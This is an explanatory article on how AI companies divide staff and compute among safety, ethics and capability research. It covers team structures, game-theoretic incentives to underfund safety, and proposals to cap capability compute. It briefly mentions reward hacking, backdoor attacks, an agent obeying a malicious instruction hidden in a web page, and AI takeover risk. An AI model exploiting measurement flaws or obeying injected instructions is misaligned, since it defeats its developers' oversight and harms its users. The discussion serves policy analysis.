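# How AI companies resource ethics and safety work compared with capability research

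## What ethics, safety and capability work are in an AI company

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, employ far more people to make their systems more capable than to keep those systems from causing harm or to judge their effects on people. Observers disagree about how large the gap is and whether it is a problem. Some say companies underfund safety and ethics. Others think the usual comparisons of headcount and spending are misleading. Still others blame the structure of the companies, where ethics staff may have a budget but lack the power to change a product. All of these arguments depend on which work is classed as ethics, safety or capability.

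Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. A typical task is to raise a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for operating a computer, such as clicking, typing and filling in forms on websites. The team changes the training or the software around the model, then runs the benchmark again.

Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its most severe risks, requires staff to find out whether a model could give someone with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat,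 beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. If it could, OpenAI must keep the model from outside users until it has strong safeguards against misuse.

Ethics work, which companies often call responsible AI, concerns fairness, privacy, labour, rights and other effects of AI on people. An ethics team might give a model several hundred job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and check whether its ratings change with the gender or ethnicity the name suggests. Someone then has to decide how much change is tolerable, or whether the company should sell the model for hiring at all.

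A single product can need ethics, safety and capability work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 AI agents, reports that OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user, for fairness, weapons risks, hacking ability and autonomy. Some work, called dual-use, also belongs in two categories at once. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes harmful answers rarer and the model more useful to customers. This overlap causes much of the difficulty in counting the resources that go to each category.

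### How ethics work and safety research differ

People who work on AI ethics and people who work on AI safety mostly ask different questions, though outsiders often treat the two as one subject. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of recourse against automated decisions came up almost only in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) almost only in the safety papers. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that people already suffer, while safety researchers try to anticipate what more capable systems could do. Both fields try to explain how models reach their outputs, but ethics researchers want explanations that a person affected by a decision can use, and safety researchers want to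 monitor and control the model.

Safety and ethics researchers also differ in their training. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces safety research to writers on existential risk such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned such worries into five technical problems. One of the five is reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success. Ethics work draws on critical theory, the social study of science and technology, and applied ethics. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) describes interviews by the researchers Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf with ethics practitioners in companies, some of whom were engineers while others came from social science, law and the humanities.

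Ethics researchers have two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, both dating from 2018. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own and publish much of their work as preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to search the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, as well as journals and conferences, to collect safety papers. Counting only conference papers will therefore tend to miss more safety research than ethics research.

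The literatures on AI ethics and AI safety are largely separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales, how directly it engages with the other field's positions and how far it combines the concerns of both fields. They classed a paper as disengaged if it scored below 3 on both scales, and 95.4% of the papers did. Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined the two sets of concerns without engaging with the other field's arguments, 32 engaged with those arguments without combining the concerns, and 59 did both. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

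It is hard to tell how much of that 95.4% is ordinary specialisation, because the study has no figure for another pair of fields to compare with. A paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss a neighbouring field. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores. Still, the result is so lopsided that it would hold even if many papers were misclassified.

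Safety and ethics researchers form largely separate communities, though many have some contact with both subjects. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of up to five co-authorships linked 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. However, among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

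The difference in standing is plainer inside companies, where research on catastrophic risk is backed by written thresholds that can delay a launch if crossed. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the company tracks a risk most closely only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A hiring tool that slightly disadvantages some applicants every day would be unlikely to qualify, however many people used it. OpenAI says its other safety measures address lesser harms. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

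Neither document sets thresholds like these for ethics work, which may have very few staff. OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left in July 2026. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* cites a person familiar with the role, who said that Bakalar had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement. The company replied that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams consider it when building models. Bakalar had made a similar point at a conference, saying that an AI developer should never rely on one person as its moral centre.

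### Where the staff sit and what they can decide

Some of these people work in a central research team with its own head and agenda. OpenAI's preparedness team, for instance, assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. A team like this can usually decide what to test and how, but someone else decides whether the company acts on the results.

Other ethics staff work in a policy or legal office. Moss and Metcalf use the term "ethics owner" for an employee who is responsible for ethics across a company, and the people they interviewed included civil liberties leads and heads of policy and legal teams as well as "responsible AI" leads. Such an office can draft the rules that customers must accept and warn a product team that a feature would break the law. Where no law applies, it mostly has to persuade, and Metcalf observed that ethics owners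 find it easier to argue for limiting a product's harms than for changes that would benefit users. The law now covers more than it did when Moss and Metcalf spoke in 2020. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

A product review group examines a system before release. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI, the group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and advises senior leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

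According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve going ahead with a model if the company's case for doing so rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. The Trust is a body of outsiders that can choose some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

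Companies also place safety or ethics staff inside the teams that build the product. They can change a design early, while changes are still easy, but they may answer to the manager who has to ship it. OpenAI moved some way in this direction in 2026, and senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI also disbanded its preparedness team that summer, which the company denies. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives the case for each arrangement. Members of a central team work at a distance from the engineers, so the team can become a place "where warnings go to be filed rather than acted on". When the work is spread out, no single team sees the whole picture, and regulators and reporters have no named team to point to afterwards.

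Whom safety staff report to matters, as well as where they sit in the company. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The change also means that safety staff answer to someone responsible for research progress.

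### From ethics teams to safety organisations

In the late 2010s the new teams were mostly ethics teams. By 2026 most of the formal machinery at frontier developers concerned safety.

- 2017: DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought, set up a research unit on ethics and society.
- 2018: The AIES and FAccT conferences began. The Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data drew attention to ethics in technology companies.
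- 2020: Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in a dispute over a research paper.
- 2023: OpenAI formed its superalignment team, to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 2024: OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team and later its AGI readiness team. In September it announced a mission alignment team, which had seven members when the company disbanded it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.
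- 2025: OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April and hired an ethics lead in August.
- 2026: Anthropic rewrote its policy in February. OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July, by The Next Web's count the second time in under two years that it had placed safety under a research lead.

### Frontier developers and agent developers

The companies in this timeline are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. An agent developer is a company whose main product is AI that acts for a user through software tools, for example by updating customer records or booking a trip. Most agent developers rent their models from frontier developers. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their survey relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Frontier developers also sell agents, so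 they can compete with the smaller firms they supply.

A company that builds agents on a rented model has reason to do little safety research of its own. The supplier has already tested the model, the renter cannot inspect its internals or retrain it freely, and customers tend to ask about data security. For example, HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, runs its Breeze agents only on OpenAI's models. It holds security and privacy certifications and has had an outside firm try to break into the system, but it has published neither the methods nor the results of that test. It leaves guardrails specific to each agent largely to the customer.

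This division of labour is a problem because an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and instructions as well as on the model. A model that gives safe answers in a chat window may still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page once it can send email. The supplier cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. As a result, according to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, "no single entity bears clear responsibility".

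Developers had published safety documents about the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents, all made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But Staufer and colleagues worked from public information, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so some of the others may test their agents without disclosing it.

### What a team can have more or less of

A safety or ethics team may have plenty of one resource and little of another. The most visible resource is staff, which analysts count in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two employees who each spend half their time on the team's work count as one. Next are compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, and money for compute and salaries. Teams also differ in how freely they can publish, which matters most when a finding embarrasses the company, and in how much authority they have over a launch, from a right to comment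 to the power to stop it. A review committee with a dozen members and almost no compute may affect a release more than a laboratory of a hundred researchers.

Public debate tends to reduce all this to a ratio, such as the share of staff who work on safety, but people can reasonably disagree about both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are researchers. Sixty of the researchers belong to teams with "safety" in the name, and another 80 spend half their time on safety, which adds the equivalent of 40 full-time researchers. The named teams make up 1.2% of all employees and 6% of researchers. Counting the part-timers as well brings the safety share of research staff to 10%. All three figures describe the same staff, yet the highest is more than eight times the lowest.

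Safety and ethics work is also hard to count in real cases. If OpenAI did disband its preparedness team, the number of teams would fall by one, but the number of people might not change, since The Next Web found no sign that anyone lost a job. OpenAI's ethics staff in early 2026 was one person according to the Financial Times, or an unknown share of several research teams according to the company. The safety share of compute looks smaller when measured against everything a company runs, including the chips that serve customers, than against the compute it uses for research and training (R&D compute). For agent developers, it is unclear which company's spending to count. HubSpot's payroll, for example, would leave out whatever OpenAI spent on testing the models that HubSpot rents.

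## The view that companies underfund safety and should reserve a share for it

People who think companies underfund safety argue from companies' incentives, so their case does not depend on an exact count of safety staff. They conclude that even a well-meaning developer will spend less on safety research than would be best for everyone, including itself. They therefore want companies to set aside a fixed share of their money or compute, either by agreement or by law. Most of this argument concerns safety research, though at least one proposal also covers ethics work.

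### The incentive argument

The argument runs in four steps.

1. A company keeps the revenue from a more capable model. Customers pay more for it, and investors value the company more highly.
2. The company bears only part of the harm. If its model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, most of the cost falls on patients and staff who never bought anything from the company. Lawsuits may recover some of that cost, but a company cannot pay out more than it is worth.
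3. Safety research uses people and chips that could have made the next model more capable. A company that alone spends heavily on safety loses ground to its rivals.
4. Every company can see this about the others. Each expects its rivals to spend little, so each spends little, even if all of them would be better off spending more.

In a simple example with invented numbers, companies A and B share a market worth $100 billion. Each can race, spending almost nothing on safety, or reserve a third of its research budget for safety. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one races, it takes $70 billion and the other gets $30 billion. Each company that races causes $100 billion of expected harm, of which $10 billion falls on A, $10 billion on B and $80 billion on everyone else.

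| Invented numbers, in $ billion | A's payoff | B's payoff | Harm to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reserve | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A races, B reserves | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| A reserves, B races | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Both race | 30 | 30 | 160 |

A gets 10 more by racing than by reserving, whatever B does. If B reserves, A gets 60 instead of 50, and if B races, A gets 30 instead of 20. B is in the same position, so both race and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by both reserving. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

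The argument depends on racing being profitable, which it is in this example because it wins a company 20 in extra sales and costs it only 10 in harm. If courts made each company pay for all the harm it caused, A would lose 30 by racing alone, and reserving would be the better choice. Neither company would race, either, if enough customers preferred the safer company to bring the extra sales from racing below 10.

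Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long hoped for something like that second outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic set out to get AI companies to compete on safety, in a "race to the top". But he argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must slow their capability gains so that prevention can keep up. He also warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. His position is notable because his company has gained from the race, though he acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that suit itself.

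There is some evidence of how strongly a frontier developer favours research over other uses of its chips. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that demand for compute had historically exceeded its supply, and described itself as "first and foremost a research lab". In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) takes this to mean that the company sells less compute than customers would buy in order to keep some for research. Gan infers that a unit of research compute is worth more to Anthropic than the revenue from selling it, partly because research keeps the company ahead of rivals. This supports the third step of the argument only indirectly, since research includes safety research. Anthropic's allowance for marginal risk also ties its launch decisions to what rivals do.

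The table describes a single choice, but real companies face each other repeatedly. In a repeated game, A can hold back as long as B does, and both may settle on restraint. This works only if each can see what the other is doing. A footnote in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that risk assessments trusted by all sides could let companies slow down gradually in this way. The group adds that such an arrangement would be fragile because any company could abandon it and restart the race.

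### Proposals for a minimum share

The best-known target comes from a 2024 article in the journal Science. In Gan's summary, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A company that met this target exactly would spend half as much on safety and ethics as on all its other research and development. Because the target groups safety with ethics, a company could meet it while spending very little on one of them. In 2023, OpenAI had promised a share of its compute rather than its budget, committing a fifth of what it then held to a single safety project.

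A company can meet a required budget share for safety by relabelling other work as safety work. Much of the work on making models follow instructions, for example, could count as either safety or capability research. The AI Futures Project addresses this by counting compute instead of money and by requiring publication. It proposes that the US government require frontier developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. These percentages are examples, and the group would adjust them as evidence came in.

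Transparent here means that the company publishes the results and code of everything it runs on the safety share, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. An auditor would then only need to check that the work was public, which is far easier than judging whether it was safety research. A company could still use the safety share for capability research, but its competitors would get the results without having to do the work. The group would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little damage if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it once the rules were working.

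However, a company that must publish its safety experiments may keep its best production code out of them, so researchers would learn less about the models it sells. The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback and proposes letting researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more in particular cases. It also mentions an alternative in which the work stays private and auditors estimate how much it would benefit the company's own models.

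The group would also protect the customer share by banning two practices. A company could not let an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buy that data, and it could not train on its customers' conversations.

The AI Futures Project does not think fixed shares are the best policy. A constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when models are more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. A fixed share also gives a company no particular reason to withdraw a model that it has caught misbehaving. The group would prefer a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. A compute share is cruder than such a limit but harder to manipulate, because risk estimates depend on judgement. Companies could lobby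 over the estimates, and a hostile government could use them against a company it disliked.

Other proposals would take effect only if a danger appeared. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources into other work, such as serving customers and building applications. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed with the White House to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but Gan points out that the accord reserves no compute for safety research.

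"Pacing" has become the usual word for all these schemes. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. As a result, Leicht argues, opponents attack things that supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. Leicht still expects governments to try some form of pacing, and thinks they will pick a bad one unless someone works out the details first.

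### Dean and Larsen's plan to move compute

A minimum share is of little use if a company can lie about it. Auditors have to confirm that the company uses the compute they can see as it says, and that it has no hidden compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every scheme for slowing AI needs both checks, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule. Even a rule that only required monitoring of AI agents would fail if the company could switch the monitoring off in a data centre the auditors did not know about.

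The most detailed procedure so far comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It has four stages.

- **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). The entry for a research job names its owner, the chip type, the time, the code and the data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that it started. The entry for a customer's request gives the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the company will train on the exchange. The company also keeps the transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that forbids this.
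- **Classification.** The company converts different chips into a common unit. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and a job that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capability work. The company also estimates how many chips were idle.
- **Disclosure.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 of the projects that it classed as non-capability work. These are a random sample weighted by compute, so a large mislabelled project is more likely to turn up than a small one.
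- **Verification.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures in documents where false statements are punishable. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's frontier AI law requires, and moving later to financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. They expect companies to check themselves more carefully as a result, since chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not lying.

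The second half of the plan is to move compute out of capability research. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an imaginary company, whose chips they divide as follows.

| Use of compute (illustrative) | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
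| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the totals that Dean and Larsen emphasise, a fall in capability work from 66% of compute to 20%. (The 1% is what remains after adding up the other uses.) Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to customers, 7 to misuse classifiers and 7 to non-capability research, which would include most safety research. The plan is therefore mainly a limit on capability research. Safety research nearly triples but still gets only about a ninth of the company's compute. That is well short of the third that Bengio and Hinton's group asked for, although their figure was a share of research budgets. As a share of research compute alone, non-capability research rises from about 6% to 37%.

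In a post introducing the plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that a somewhat tighter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

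Dean and Larsen also say that the basic procedure could not withstand a company determined to cheat. The company might rent compute elsewhere and keep it out of the log, or label capability work as something else. Staff could also mislabel work without intending to deceive, because the company looks better whenever a borderline project isn't counted as capability work. Dean and Larsen argue that with additional checks, an audit could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat.

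That 6% is a target for the accuracy of the compute accounts, and no auditor has yet achieved it at a real company. How accurate the accounts would be depends on whether the 6% is a share of all compute or of the reported figure. Suppose a company reports that 20% of its compute goes to capability work. If the error is 6% of all its compute, the true figure could be 26%, almost a third more than reported. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the true one would be at most about 21%, which would hardly matter.

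People who want to slow AI down also disagree about whether to limit compute at all. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather stop companies from using their newest models for their own research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about as good or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay on using new models does more in the long run, so they favour both if politics allows.

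### Gan's model: who should give up the compute

If a company gives safety research more compute, it has to take that compute from another use. Dean and Larsen propose taking it from capability research, and giving more to customers as well. Gan uses an economic model to examine whether the compute for safety should come from capability research or from customers.

In the model, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At "full speed" the assumed shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The safety share is not far from Anthropic's estimate of about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can do all of a company's programming and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed this period lasts 18 months. The company's compute doubles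 every six months, and research also speeds up because better models do more of it, as Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains.

The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. At any moment the risk per month is

λ = (h + k·v) · e^(−S)

where h is the danger from running models at their current level of capability, k is the danger from each further step in capability, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress means more months of exposure to h, but the total danger from the steps themselves stays the same. Safety knowledge reduces both, and adding about 0.69 to S halves all later risk. If H is the sum of λ over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this at 75% for full speed, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

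Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of what a company normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Under these assumptions, doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

If the compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Halving capability research's share, for instance, would lengthen the takeoff period by about four months. That gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so in Gan's main case a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer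 for better models and for the chips that will no longer be needed for capability research once the takeoff period ends.

The better source of extra safety compute, customers or capability research, is the one that reduces danger more for the same loss of service to customers. This depends mainly on how many of the chips freed after the takeoff period customers could use. Gan puts the break-even point at 63.5% of all compute. If customers could use more than that, they benefit a lot from finishing sooner, so they should give up the extra safety compute now. If they could use less, a delay does them little harm, and capability research should give up some compute as well. Taking compute from customers provides about a third more safety for the same loss of service when they can use every freed chip, and taking it from capability research is better by about the same margin when they can use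 none.

Gan then imagines a regulator who wants to reduce the danger under two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth, and no new capability may arrive more than a year late. Within these limits, the safety share could rise from 5% to 14.8% throughout the period, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 58%.

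Varying the share over time improves on this. The best rule Gan found for customers alone puts more than a third of all compute into safety at the start and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early knowledge protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less at the start because there is less compute and the models are weaker. This rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well would lower it by at most one more percentage point.

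These probabilities depend on the numbers Gan put into the model. The 75% comes from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%, a figure based on the same example. The fall to 51% is not evidence that safety research works well, because the model assumes that it does. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a version where the danger continues afterwards, a constant safety share that costs the same leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

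The argument about who should give up compute depends less on these guesses. The break-even point is 63.5% whether the full-speed risk is 75% or 25%, and it hardly changes if the takeoff period lasts 9 or 36 months. It does change with how quickly research slows when it loses compute, how much customers mind losing a little more service, and how much the regulator is willing to take from customers. When customers' permitted loss exceeds about 30%, taking compute from capability research does less damage than taking it from customers, even if they could later use every freed chip, because they have so little compute left to give.

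The result can also reverse within the range of shares that companies report. If capability research already takes more than 64% of a company's compute, the company should reduce that share regardless of what customers could use later. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. This conclusion is reasonable, but the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

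Gan's model leaves out the incentive argument. It has a single company with no aims of its own, a regulator that can see and enforce how the company uses its compute, and a one-year limit on delay in place of rivals. The model therefore offers some guidance on where a required share should come from, but it doesn't cover whether companies would resist the requirement or what their rivals would do.

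### Would more money for company safety teams help?

All of these proposals assume that safety research inside AI companies makes the world safer, or at least does no harm, which some critics doubt. One worry is that a respected safety team gives a company legitimacy by reassuring customers, recruits and legislators, and may weaken the case for regulation. It also employs people who might otherwise criticise the company from outside. If the team can only advise on a launch, it may reassure the public without protecting them much.

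A second worry is that safety research speeds up capability research. Training on people's ratings, for instance, began partly as alignment research at OpenAI and DeepMind, and later helped make ChatGPT a popular product. Monitoring could have a similar effect, because a company that can watch its agents closely can let them do more. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two. In estimating the effects of its proposal, it assumes that giving 25% of compute to safety would advance capabilities as much as giving another 5% to capability research.

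Gan's model gives a third reason for doubt. If safety research produces no useful knowledge, moving compute to it from capability research increases the total danger, because the company takes longer to pass through each dangerous stage. In the case Gan examines, a slower pace by itself adds danger even if safety research is of some use, as long as it is less than about a sixth as productive as the model assumes.

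The AI Futures Project answers the second worry by having companies publish the research they do with their safety share, which removes a company's private reason to spend that share on capability research. But publication does not stop the acceleration and may spread it, since every rival can use what the company publishes. This is presumably why the group wants to start with such a small share. Dean and Larsen would count mixed work against the company's limited allowance for capability work. That is safer, but it may squeeze out some of the most useful safety research, which often involves training better models.

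The AI Futures Project would let companies meet the requirement by giving compute to independent safety organisations. This would address the concern about legitimacy by separating the research from the company's reputation, although outsiders may know less about the company's systems. Defenders of in-house teams can also reply that a company without one would probably still build and sell its models, with fewer people inside who understood what could go wrong. Employees also do not always shield their employers from criticism. In 2026 more than 1,000 people at frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter is weaker evidence about safety teams than about staff in general.

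How much these doubts matter depends on where the extra resources come from. They most weaken a proposal that gives a safety team more money and leaves capability research as it is, because its benefit depends entirely on what the team achieves. They weaken Dean and Larsen's plan less, because it sends most of the freed compute to customers and would slow capability research even if the safety team achieved very little. According to Gan, whether such a slowdown would reduce the danger depends on how much people learn in the extra time.

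## The view that the usual ratios mislead

A company that gives 6% of its research compute to safety may be neglecting safety, but the percentage may also be a poor measure of the company's safety work. People who think such ratios mislead make four arguments. Much safety research needs little compute. Training, product and security teams do safety work that is left out of counts of safety researchers. Analysts tend to leave out dual-use work, which makes models both safer and more capable. And a company with leading models can raise standards at its rivals, an effect that isn't included in its own ratio.

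Better records could settle much of the argument over compute, scattered staff and dual-use work. The claim about rivals is harder to check, because it depends on what other companies would have done anyway.

### Research that needs little compute

Capability research is expensive because the surest way to test a training method is to train a model with it, often a large one. Many safety tasks are cheaper, such as reading an agent's transcripts for signs of deception, working out how a terrorist might use a model's advice, or designing a test that takes minutes to run.

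Safety's share of compute can be far lower than its share of staff. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety, and that each capability researcher uses ten times as much compute as each safety researcher. Safety then has 20% of the research staff and 2.4% of the compute. Doubling the safety team's compute would raise that to 4.8%, but might achieve little if the team was short of people or ideas rather than compute.

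Gan's model allows for this by assuming that half of a company's normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute. Gan finds that when this portion is large, extra safety compute helps relatively little, while slowing capability research gives that learning more time. The argument is therefore only partly a defence of the companies, since it weakens the case for a minimum safety share but strengthens the case for a limit on capability research. The true portion could be much smaller than half, though.

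The AI Futures Project points out that some safety research does need a lot of compute, either for experiments beforehand or while a model is running, for example to improve monitoring. Researchers also tend to propose projects that fit the compute they have, so a team that uses little may have given up asking for more. A company could find out by recording how much compute its safety staff request and how often it turns them down.

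Some safety work is also shifting from people to compute. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The method had to find jailbreaks in the company's chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October with an automated system. Computers can now do work that had depended on hundreds of people. If more safety research is automated this way, it will become less true that safety needs little compute.

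### Safety work outside the safety team

Some engineers do safety work even though they are unlikely to have "safety" in their job titles. Examples include a security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model, a training engineer who filters instructions for growing pathogens out of the training data, and a product engineer who makes an agent ask before it sends a payment.

Counting only research could leave out much of a company's safety work. Dean and Larsen describe an imaginary company whose misuse classifiers use as much compute as its research that has little effect on capabilities. An analyst who counted only that research would miss half of the combined total. A real company's classifiers could use much more or much less.

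A fair count would also have to include the capability work scattered across teams. If work on an agent's permissions counts as safety, then work on making the agent faster or more reliable counts as capability, whichever team does it. Product and infrastructure teams do a lot of this work. Counting everyone's work could leave the safety share unchanged or even lower it.

Companies also choose their own definitions. One might count the engineers who block spam accounts as safety staff, for instance, while another leaves them out. Developers make similar choices when they test models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able, through its AI Office, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. But as Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), developers still take their own positions on what "safe"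 means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling companies how to make them. Staff counts could benefit from a similar taxonomy.

Companies sometimes justify spreading safety work across teams by saying that "safety is everyone's job". This can be true, but it can also hide a cut. Suppose a company moves all 30 members of its safety team into product teams, where each is supposed to spend half their time on safety. That leaves 15 full-time equivalents. If 300 other engineers each start to spend 5% of their time on safety, they make up the missing 15, and the company has integrated the work without reducing it. But if a launch is running late, the former safety staff might spend only a tenth of their time on safety, and the other engineers might never start. Safety work would then fall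 to 3 full-time equivalents, though the company could still accurately say that nobody lost a job.

An outsider cannot tell from an announcement alone whether a reorganisation has integrated safety work or cut it, and this includes the reorganisations OpenAI has described as integration. Records of how staff spent their time before and after the change would be the most direct evidence. It would also help to know whether a named person is still responsible for each test, whether that person can delay a launch without the product manager's consent, and whether the company runs as many tests on each new model as it used to. If the tests become fewer or shorter while models become more capable, a cut is the more likely explanation.

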